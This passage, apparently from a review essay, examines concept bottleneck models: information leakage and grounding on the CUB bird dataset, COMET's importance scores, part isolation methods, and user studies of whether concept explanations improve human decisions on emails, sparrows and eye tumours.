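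| Area behind each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy recoverable from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Going from the whole photograph to the largest patch lowers species accuracy by 29 points but attribute accuracy by only five. Most of the information about species in the original scores apparently came from outside the patch that showed the attribute. Some of that information may have been legitimate evidence about the attributes, since a small patch can't show the shape of a whole wing. The two backbones also differ in more than patch size. But the resulting species accuracy is close to the 37% that the attribute labels support.

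Training the scores to help with classification added leakage. With 33-pixel patches, species could be recovered from the scores with 55% accuracy after joint training, up from 43%, while attribute accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. The size of the scores also matters. In a standard bottleneck, an embedding with a large norm tended to switch on many attributes at once. When Saralajew and colleagues removed differences in size and kept only direction, attribute accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Two sets of scores can therefore describe a bird's attributes about equally well even though its species is much easier to predict from one set than the other.

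### The head stands in for the wing

The patches also made it possible to check where each score came from. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the patch with the strongest response lay close to the right part of the bird:

| Part the attribute describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on photograph-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
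| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With species-level labels, the model usually predicted the attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head. Species-level labelling encourages this because it gives the same attributes to every photograph of a species. The head is a good clue to the species, so it also predicts the other attributes, even those of a wing that is out of view. With photograph-level labels, the model relied less on the head but still located tails and legs poorly.

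A second test blurred the part that an attribute describes. A grounded score should drop when its part is blurred, and drop more than when something else is blurred. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by only 0.034 on average. That drop was 0.017 larger than the drop from blurring a random region and 0.003 larger than the drop from blurring an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, while a user watching the attribute scores would have seen almost no change in them.

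The patch-based model responded much more, with an average drop of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random region. Much of this drop came from the head, where blurring lowered attribute scores by 0.755, compared with only 0.135 for other parts. Restricting a score to a small patch makes it possible to see what the score depends on, but doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right patch.

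### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If no concept covers scales, for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. A model can then either make avoidable mistakes or use information that the list leaves out. The argument is even stronger in few-shot learning, because nobody can know which attributes will distinguish species that have yet to appear.

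He proposes allowing leakage but keeping it away from the named concepts. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack, and if everything the model uses about a concept is in the component that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, training also penalizes the classification error measured after all the named concepts are set to their true values, so the model has to make good use of those values.

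Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with 22 attributes. A bottleneck without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same attributes, 500 unnamed numbers and the extra loss identified 73.3%, predicted the attributes about as well, and benefited more from corrections. He also compared the two models' five largest weights for every species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two leak-free models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the average fell to 2.0.

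The overlap in weights suggests that the leaky model uses the named attributes in much the same way as the leak-free one. But those attributes don't account for the other 26 points of accuracy, and the overlap doesn't show that the scores are grounded. A classifier can give "red wing" a sensible weight even if the score itself depends on the head. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless, but ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

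A partial explanation can still be useful if the user knows that it is partial, which Zarei and Komeili's on-or-off design makes possible.

### What carries over to few-shot tasks

The audit tested ordinary classification. A few-shot learner is tested on species it wasn't trained on, so it can't recognise the species first and then report a memorised list of attributes. It can still use associations that held among the training species. If birds with a certain head usually had red wings, the model may wrongly report red wings on a new species with a similar head.

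This may partly explain why Zarei and Komeili's attribute model gets only 77–79% of attributes right on new species, far below the 95% in the audit. The two figures come from different attribute lists and networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Tiny leaks matter less in few-shot tasks because the model cannot train a label predictor to exploit them. The attribute model compares squared distances, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.84 adds only 0.0009 to the distance from the wrong species. Even if all 312 attributes leaked this much, the total would be 0.28, which gives the right species a probability of 57% when there are two candidates. Larger leaks still matter, because any difference that is consistent across photographs of a species brings a query closer to the right prototype, even if the score doesn't measure the concept it is named after.

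### COMET's importance scores can mislead

COMET has no attribute scores. It explains a decision by ranking concepts such as the beak and the wing, and its importance score for a concept is the inverse of the distance between the query and the class prototype on that concept. A small distance means high importance. This measures how typical the query's beak is of a raven, which is different from how much the beak contributed to the decision. In this made-up example, the model chooses between two species:

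| Concept | Distance to raven prototype | Distance to crow prototype | Importance for raven | Raven's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wing | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 6 |

The beak ranks first, with an importance score three times the wing's, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is equally close to both species. The distances total 4 for raven and 10 for crow, so the model gives raven a probability of 99.8%. Removing the beak changes the totals to 3 and 9 and leaves that probability the same, while removing the wing instead lowers it to 50%.

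COMET already computes what a better explanation needs. Its classification rule implies that

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{raven}\mid x)}{p(\text{crow}\mid x)} = \sum_j \Big(d_{\text{crow}}^{(j)} - d_{\text{raven}}^{(j)}\Big)$$

where d is the distance to each species' prototype on concept j. The terms of this sum are the numbers in the last column, and they add up exactly to the model's preference for raven over crow. Ranking concepts by these differences would put the wing first. It would also make clear that an explanation depends on the alternative, since the beak might be decisive between a raven and a sparrow.

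Cao and colleagues also compute each concept's importance for a whole class, from the average distance between the class's members and its prototype. On birds, the beak, belly and forehead most often ranked highest. They note that the beak ranks highest for the parakeet auklet, which has a nearly round beak, and the belly for the Cape May warbler, which has a striped belly. These results are plausible, but a few well-chosen species are weak evidence. The beak is also visible more often than other parts, and COMET's substitute for hidden parts could lower the other parts' rankings.

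Their check on mouse cells is more systematic. For each cell type in the test organs, they found the genes whose activity set it apart, then treated the Gene Ontology terms that were unusually common among those genes as the correct answers. They ranked all 190 terms by COMET's importance scores. On average, the top 20 contained 71% of the correct terms, compared with about 11% (20/190) expected from a random ranking.

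This result is strong evidence that COMET's ranking agrees with biology, and the ranking clearly contains information about which gene functions characterise a cell type. But Cao and colleagues derived the correct answers from the cells and their labels, without examining how COMET made its decisions. A model that relied on entirely different genes could still produce a ranking that matched the biology. And if a model had learned to use the wrong genes, an accurate account of its decisions would score badly on this test.

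A test of faithfulness would remove a group of genes and check whether the prediction changes as much as the group's importance score suggests. Cao and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't compare COMET with a single fixed ranking for all cell types. Some broad terms may be correct for many cell types, in which case a fixed ranking would do much better than 11%.

### What a mask guarantees

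For cells and news articles, COMET applies the concept mask before the network processes the input. This guarantees that the part of the distance that belongs to one gene function can depend only on the genes listed under that function. The guarantee needs no test because the other genes never reach that concept learner. The exception is the concept that covers the whole input.

For birds, COMET applies the masks after the convolutions, so the guarantee is much weaker. Each layer of the standard four-layer network combines neighbouring cells and then halves the resolution, so one cell of the final feature map can respond to a window 46 pixels wide in a photograph 84 pixels wide. The features at the beak may therefore include information from most of the head and some of the breast. Masking the photograph first gives about the same accuracy, but the two versions may still use different evidence.

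The problem is worse in vision transformers, which many newer models use as their backbone, because every patch of the image can exchange information with every other patch. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how specific features are to their part of the image. For example, they predicted wing attributes from the features at the wing and then from the features at other parts, and took the difference in average precision as the specificity. With DINOv3, a widely used pretrained transformer, the average difference on CUB was only 0.019 when they applied the masks after the network. Features at the head predicted wing attributes nearly as well as features at the wing did.

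Isolating the parts from the start (early masking), so that no information could pass between them, raised the specificity to 0.070. Across the seven backbones tested both with and without early masking, it made specificity 1.2 to 3.7 times as high on CUB and about 4 to 15 times as high on photographs of faces. Specificity on CUB stays low even with early masking because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated, so a model that sees only the head can often predict the colour of the wing correctly.

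### Methods that enforce grounding

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) tie each concept to example images that a person can inspect. Their model cuts a photograph into parts, matches each part to the most similar learned prototype, and copies that prototype's list of concepts. A table shows every prototype as a picture next to its concepts, so a user can spot a wrong label and correct it for all future predictions.

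To test such corrections, they trained the model on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels. Correcting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. On CUB, the model identified 63.4% of the birds, compared with 63.6% for a standard bottleneck, so the extra transparency barely reduced accuracy. However, for CUB they treated the whole photograph as one part, so the model reports a red wing because the whole photograph resembles a picture of a red-winged bird. A user can see which picture it resembled, but not whether the wing contributed to the match.

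Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, enforce the separation of parts directly. They first took existing models that explain a decision through image regions and processed each region on its own. The table gives accuracy on CUB in per cent. The last row is their own model, IsoPartFormer, which trains with isolated parts from the start:

| Model | Information can pass between regions | Regions isolated afterwards | Retrained with isolated regions |
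|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.2 | not applicable | 90.7 |

The middle column exaggerates the dependence on leakage, because networks also perform worse on a kind of input they never trained on. After retraining, PDiscoFormer is only 3.7 points below its original accuracy. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT stay far below theirs, so both seem to need information from outside the regions they display.

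IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts and processes each separately. It also processes the parts in pairs, because some evidence depends on two parts together. The score for a species is the exact sum of the contributions from the parts and pairs, much as COMET's preference for one species is a sum over concepts. Isolating the parts lowers accuracy by 1.5 points in the version shown here and by 0.7 points with a larger backbone.

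Tomczyk and colleagues also ran the kind of test that COMET's importance scores still need. They removed each part from the photograph and compared the effect with the contribution the model had assigned to that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the larger version of IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other models. When they replaced a part with a plain colour, five earlier models still assigned it 66–86% of its original evidence, compared with 6% for IsoPartFormer.

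IsoPartFormer finds its parts without human labels, so a person has to look at the parts and name them. Like the CUB audit, these tests use species the model was trained on. Isolation doesn't require familiar species, though, and COMET could adopt it by masking the photograph first, which would make it slower. If COMET did that and ranked its concepts by their contribution to the margin, each bird part would get credit only for the pixels in its own box. The whole-photograph concept would need a separate line in the explanation, because it can still respond to the branch.

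## Whether people decide better with concept explanations

A faithful explanation can still be of little use to the person reading it. A concept-based model might help a birdwatcher understand why it answered "raven", notice when that answer is wrong, correct the mistake, or identify more birds than she would alone. Each of these benefits needs its own experiment. To test understanding, researchers can ask people whether they see a concept in the photographs where the model reports it. To test whether people notice errors, researchers have to include cases the model gets wrong. To test correction, they need real people to change the scores, whereas the attribute model's corrections were simulated. To test whether people identify more birds with explanations, they need one comparison group that works without the model and another that sees only its answer. The second group is necessary because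 a model that is right more often than its users can help them without explaining anything.

### Do people see what the concept names describe?

Yang and colleagues had 477 online workers rate the factuality and groundability of LaBo's phrases. Factuality measures whether a phrase fits its class. Workers saw ten photographs of, say, ravens and picked those that "shaggy throat" described. Groundability measures whether CLIP's scores for the phrase agree with human judgment. For this measure, workers saw the ten photographs that CLIP matched most strongly with "shaggy throat", whatever the species. If they picked two, the groundability was 20%.

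Three workers rated each phrase, and the ratings covered the five most heavily weighted phrases for 20 classes per dataset. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets in per cent:

| Version of LaBo | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0 | 14.1 |
| Phrases chosen at random | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| Random initial weights | 14.1 | 20.2 |

Some of the phrases that count against the 24% factuality score may still be true, since a true phrase about the throat won't fit a photograph taken from behind, and pairs of workers agreed on only about 70% of their judgments. The groundability figure is more worrying, because even in the photographs where CLIP's score for a phrase was highest, workers saw the property in only about one in seven.

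LaBo's rule for selecting discriminative, varied phrases improved accuracy over random selection but lowered groundability by eight points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule picking more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match with images. CLIP may be especially unreliable when a phrase combines attributes. For example, it could give a bird a high score for "red and black bill" when the red and black are elsewhere on the bird.

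The rule may add to the problem because it relies on CLIP's scores without checking which visual features produce them. If CLIP gives "shaggy throat" a high score for ravens because of their overall shape, the rule still counts the phrase as discriminative.

The trade-off did not appear on ImageNet, where the rule improved both ratings. On nine of the other ten datasets, randomly chosen phrases were better grounded. On CUB, for example, groundability was 15.6% with the rule and 23.1% without it.

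People did better with concepts that had no names to begin with. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, introduced BotCL, a bottleneck that learns its concepts without labels and highlights where each one appears in an image. Participants looked at the highlighted regions for one concept and chose phrases for them from a fixed list, or answered "none of them". Each concept had 20 participants for handwritten digits and 30 for birds. For comparison, other participants saw regions that the researchers had marked by hand, or random scribbles:

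| Regions | Digits: found a phrase | Digits: pairs in agreement | Birds: found a phrase | Birds: pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by hand | 100% | 84% | 95% | 60% |
| BotCL | 83% | 58% | 87% | 53% |
| Random | 12% | 16% | 21% | 20% |

On birds, people recognised BotCL's concepts almost as often as the hand-marked ones and agreed on them nearly as well. But they often gave similar phrases to different concepts. On a measure of this overlap, where lower is better, BotCL scored 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the hand-marked regions and 0.57 for the random ones. The test also can't show whether the phrase people chose describes what the model uses. If everyone calls a region "yellow head", the model may still be responding to the shape of the head.

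### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found in studies with people that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, and possibly beyond fewer. The explanations they studied relate a trained model's outputs to labelled concepts. The limit should also matter for concept bottleneck models, since people have to read a list of concepts there too.

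Many of the models described so far exceed this limit, from the attribute model with about 97 attributes per one-shot task to LaBo with 10,000 phrases for CUB. Designers can shorten the list to the top few concepts, but if the rest contribute much to the decision, the list is readable but leaves out most of the reasons. A model with few concepts, such as IsoPartFormer with its six bird parts, doesn't have this problem.

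Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, so a long list of concepts is likely to contain more mistakes as well as being tiring to read.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the most informative test of whether concepts improve decisions. They point out that earlier studies were small. One by Das and colleagues had 15 people per condition, and one by Furby and colleagues had 13, who played Blackjack.

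The researchers' own two studies recruited people online and had 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know this task, but concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are open to interpretation. In the second, 342 people saw three examples each of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows, then classified photographs of them. Few people know these birds, but anyone can check a concept like "striped chest". Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails.

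Both bottlenecks used six concepts, partly because of the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues had found. Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong, and received no feedback. Bogani and colleagues assigned people to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
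| None | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Model's answer | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer for people who had support with the odds for people who had none, after adjusting for differences between participants and items.

On emails, people were more accurate with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, only the two groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the unaided group, but neither was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high with editable concepts as with the answer alone. The figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.1 for this ratio, before any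 correction for multiple comparisons, so editable concepts may add a useful benefit or none.

The strongest result in favour of concepts excludes the 30 of 86 people who never edited one. The rest classified 86% of the sparrows correctly, significantly more than the 79% for people shown only the answer (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit concepts may be trying harder, and the group shown only the answer still includes its less motivated members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not help as much on emails. It still raised the odds ratio there from 1.65 to 2.04, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 on sparrows, so motivation could explain a good part of the improvement.

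The unaided sparrow group accounted for 130 of the 196 people excluded from that study for failing an attention check. Those who remained in the group were probably more careful than average, so the benefit of support may be larger than the table suggests.

### Noticing and correcting errors

People noticed more of the model's mistakes on emails when they could see its concepts. On emails the model got wrong, people answered correctly 68% of the time when they could see but not edit the concepts, compared with 55% when they saw only the model's answer.

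This did not happen with sparrows. Judging from the published averages, when the model was wrong, unaided people were right roughly 70% of the time, people who saw only the model's answer 55%, people who also saw fixed concepts 50%, and people who could edit the concepts 60%. Each person saw only two such birds, and none of these differences is statistically significant, but there is no sign that concepts protected people from the model's errors. The overall gain came from birds the model got right, where concepts raised accuracy from 74% without support to about 90%. Perhaps people who know what a phishing email looks like can use the concepts to check the model, while novices looking at sparrows mostly use them as a reason to agree with it.

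People were more likely to change wrong concept scores than right ones. They changed 33% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones on sparrows, and 22% and 9% on emails. These edits fell far short of the perfect corrections in simulations. Sparrow answers were correct 88% of the time when people had edited at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't, but there was no such difference on emails. The sparrow comparison doesn't prove that editing helped, because people chose when to edit.

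Some of the sparrow concepts also had misleading names. Bogani and colleagues trained one score on "brown crown" but showed it to participants as "crested head", which they defined as a tuft of feathers. They labelled another, trained on nape colour, as eyebrow colour. A participant who corrected "crested head" was therefore changing a score trained on crown colour.

Editable concepts made people slightly more confident about sparrows, but not about emails. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the groups, but people who had edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice. That may be healthy, since they had just been looking at its mistakes.

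Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use them. Their results fit this conclusion, but the two studies differ in both how familiar the task is and how clear the concepts are, so they can't show which matters more. An experiment with unfamiliar birds and vague concepts would help separate the two effects.

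### Doctors and a rare eye cancer

Expert users are harder to recruit, so studies of them are weaker. According to Bogani and colleagues, Furby's team also tested people with expertise in dermatology, but included neither a group that worked unaided nor one that saw only the model's answer.

In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied melanoma inside the eye, for which examples are scarce because it affects only about five people per million. Doctors have to distinguish it from two other tumours. The researchers collected scans from 750 patients over 18 years. GPT-4 extracted concepts from the medical reports of 97 of these patients, and two senior ophthalmologists checked the list. The bottleneck has 103 concepts, such as "late-stage staining", and shows the doctor the ten with the highest scores. Doctors can adjust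 these scores.

Six ophthalmologists in training and two senior specialists made diagnoses with and without the model, two months apart:

| Doctors | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, alone | 51.9% | 38.5% |
| Junior, with the model | 65.5% | 54.7% |
| Senior, alone | 91.4% | 84.6% |
| Senior, with the model | 91.4% | 85.7% |

The junior doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 26%, while the seniors hardly improved. The 42% gain in diagnostic accuracy that the abstract reports is the relative increase in the juniors' F1 score.

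Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most patients have melanoma. In the test set, 39 of the 58 patients did, so if the doctors saw these patients, always answering "melanoma" would have been right 67% of the time. But that strategy would have an F1 score of only 27%, so the juniors' higher score suggests they got better at recognising the rarer tumours.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the concepts, because no group saw the model's diagnosis without them. If the unaided session came first, the juniors also had two more months of training before the aided one. The model alone had an F1 score of 91.0%, compared with 54.7% for the juniors with its help, so they would have done much better by accepting its diagnosis. Perhaps the concepts didn't convey enough of what the model had found. Only about half of its ten highest-scoring concepts matched those that ophthalmologists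 had marked for the same patient.

### Do these results apply to few-shot learning?

None of these five works tested people using a few-shot learner on few-shot tasks. The eye-tumour model comes from a field with few patients, but it trained on dozens to hundreds of examples of each of the three tumour types it diagnosed. LaBo can learn from a few examples, but the workers rated versions trained on full datasets.

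The sparrow study comes closest. Its model learned the six concepts from 198 other species, so both sparrows were new to the concept predictor. Its label predictor then learned from the concept labels of 25 photographs of one sparrow and 26 of the other. Because these labels were assigned per species, the 51 examples contained only two different lists of concepts, and one example of each species would have supplied both. The participants similarly had only three photographs of each species.

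The best reason to expect these results to carry over to few-shot learning is that its users often face classes they don't know well, which is when Bogani and colleagues found concepts most promising. The limit on how many concepts people can use should also carry over, because it depends on the reader and not on how many examples the model had.

The main reason for doubt is that the sparrow study removed many of the difficulties of few-shot learning. Bogani and colleagues knew both species in advance and picked six attributes that distinguished them. They kept only photographs that showed the relevant body parts, and fixed the model's accuracy at 80%. Zarei and Komeili's attribute model is right only 56% of the time on 5-way 1-shot bird tasks, and its attribute lists are much less reliable. With such a model, users would gain less by agreeing with it and would need to catch many more errors,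 which the sparrow participants did not do well even when shown concepts.

It therefore seems safe to apply the reading limit to few-shot learners, but not the gains in accuracy. A direct test could keep the four kinds of support from the sparrow study, but give people one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and use a few-shot model's actual predictions, including all its mistakes.
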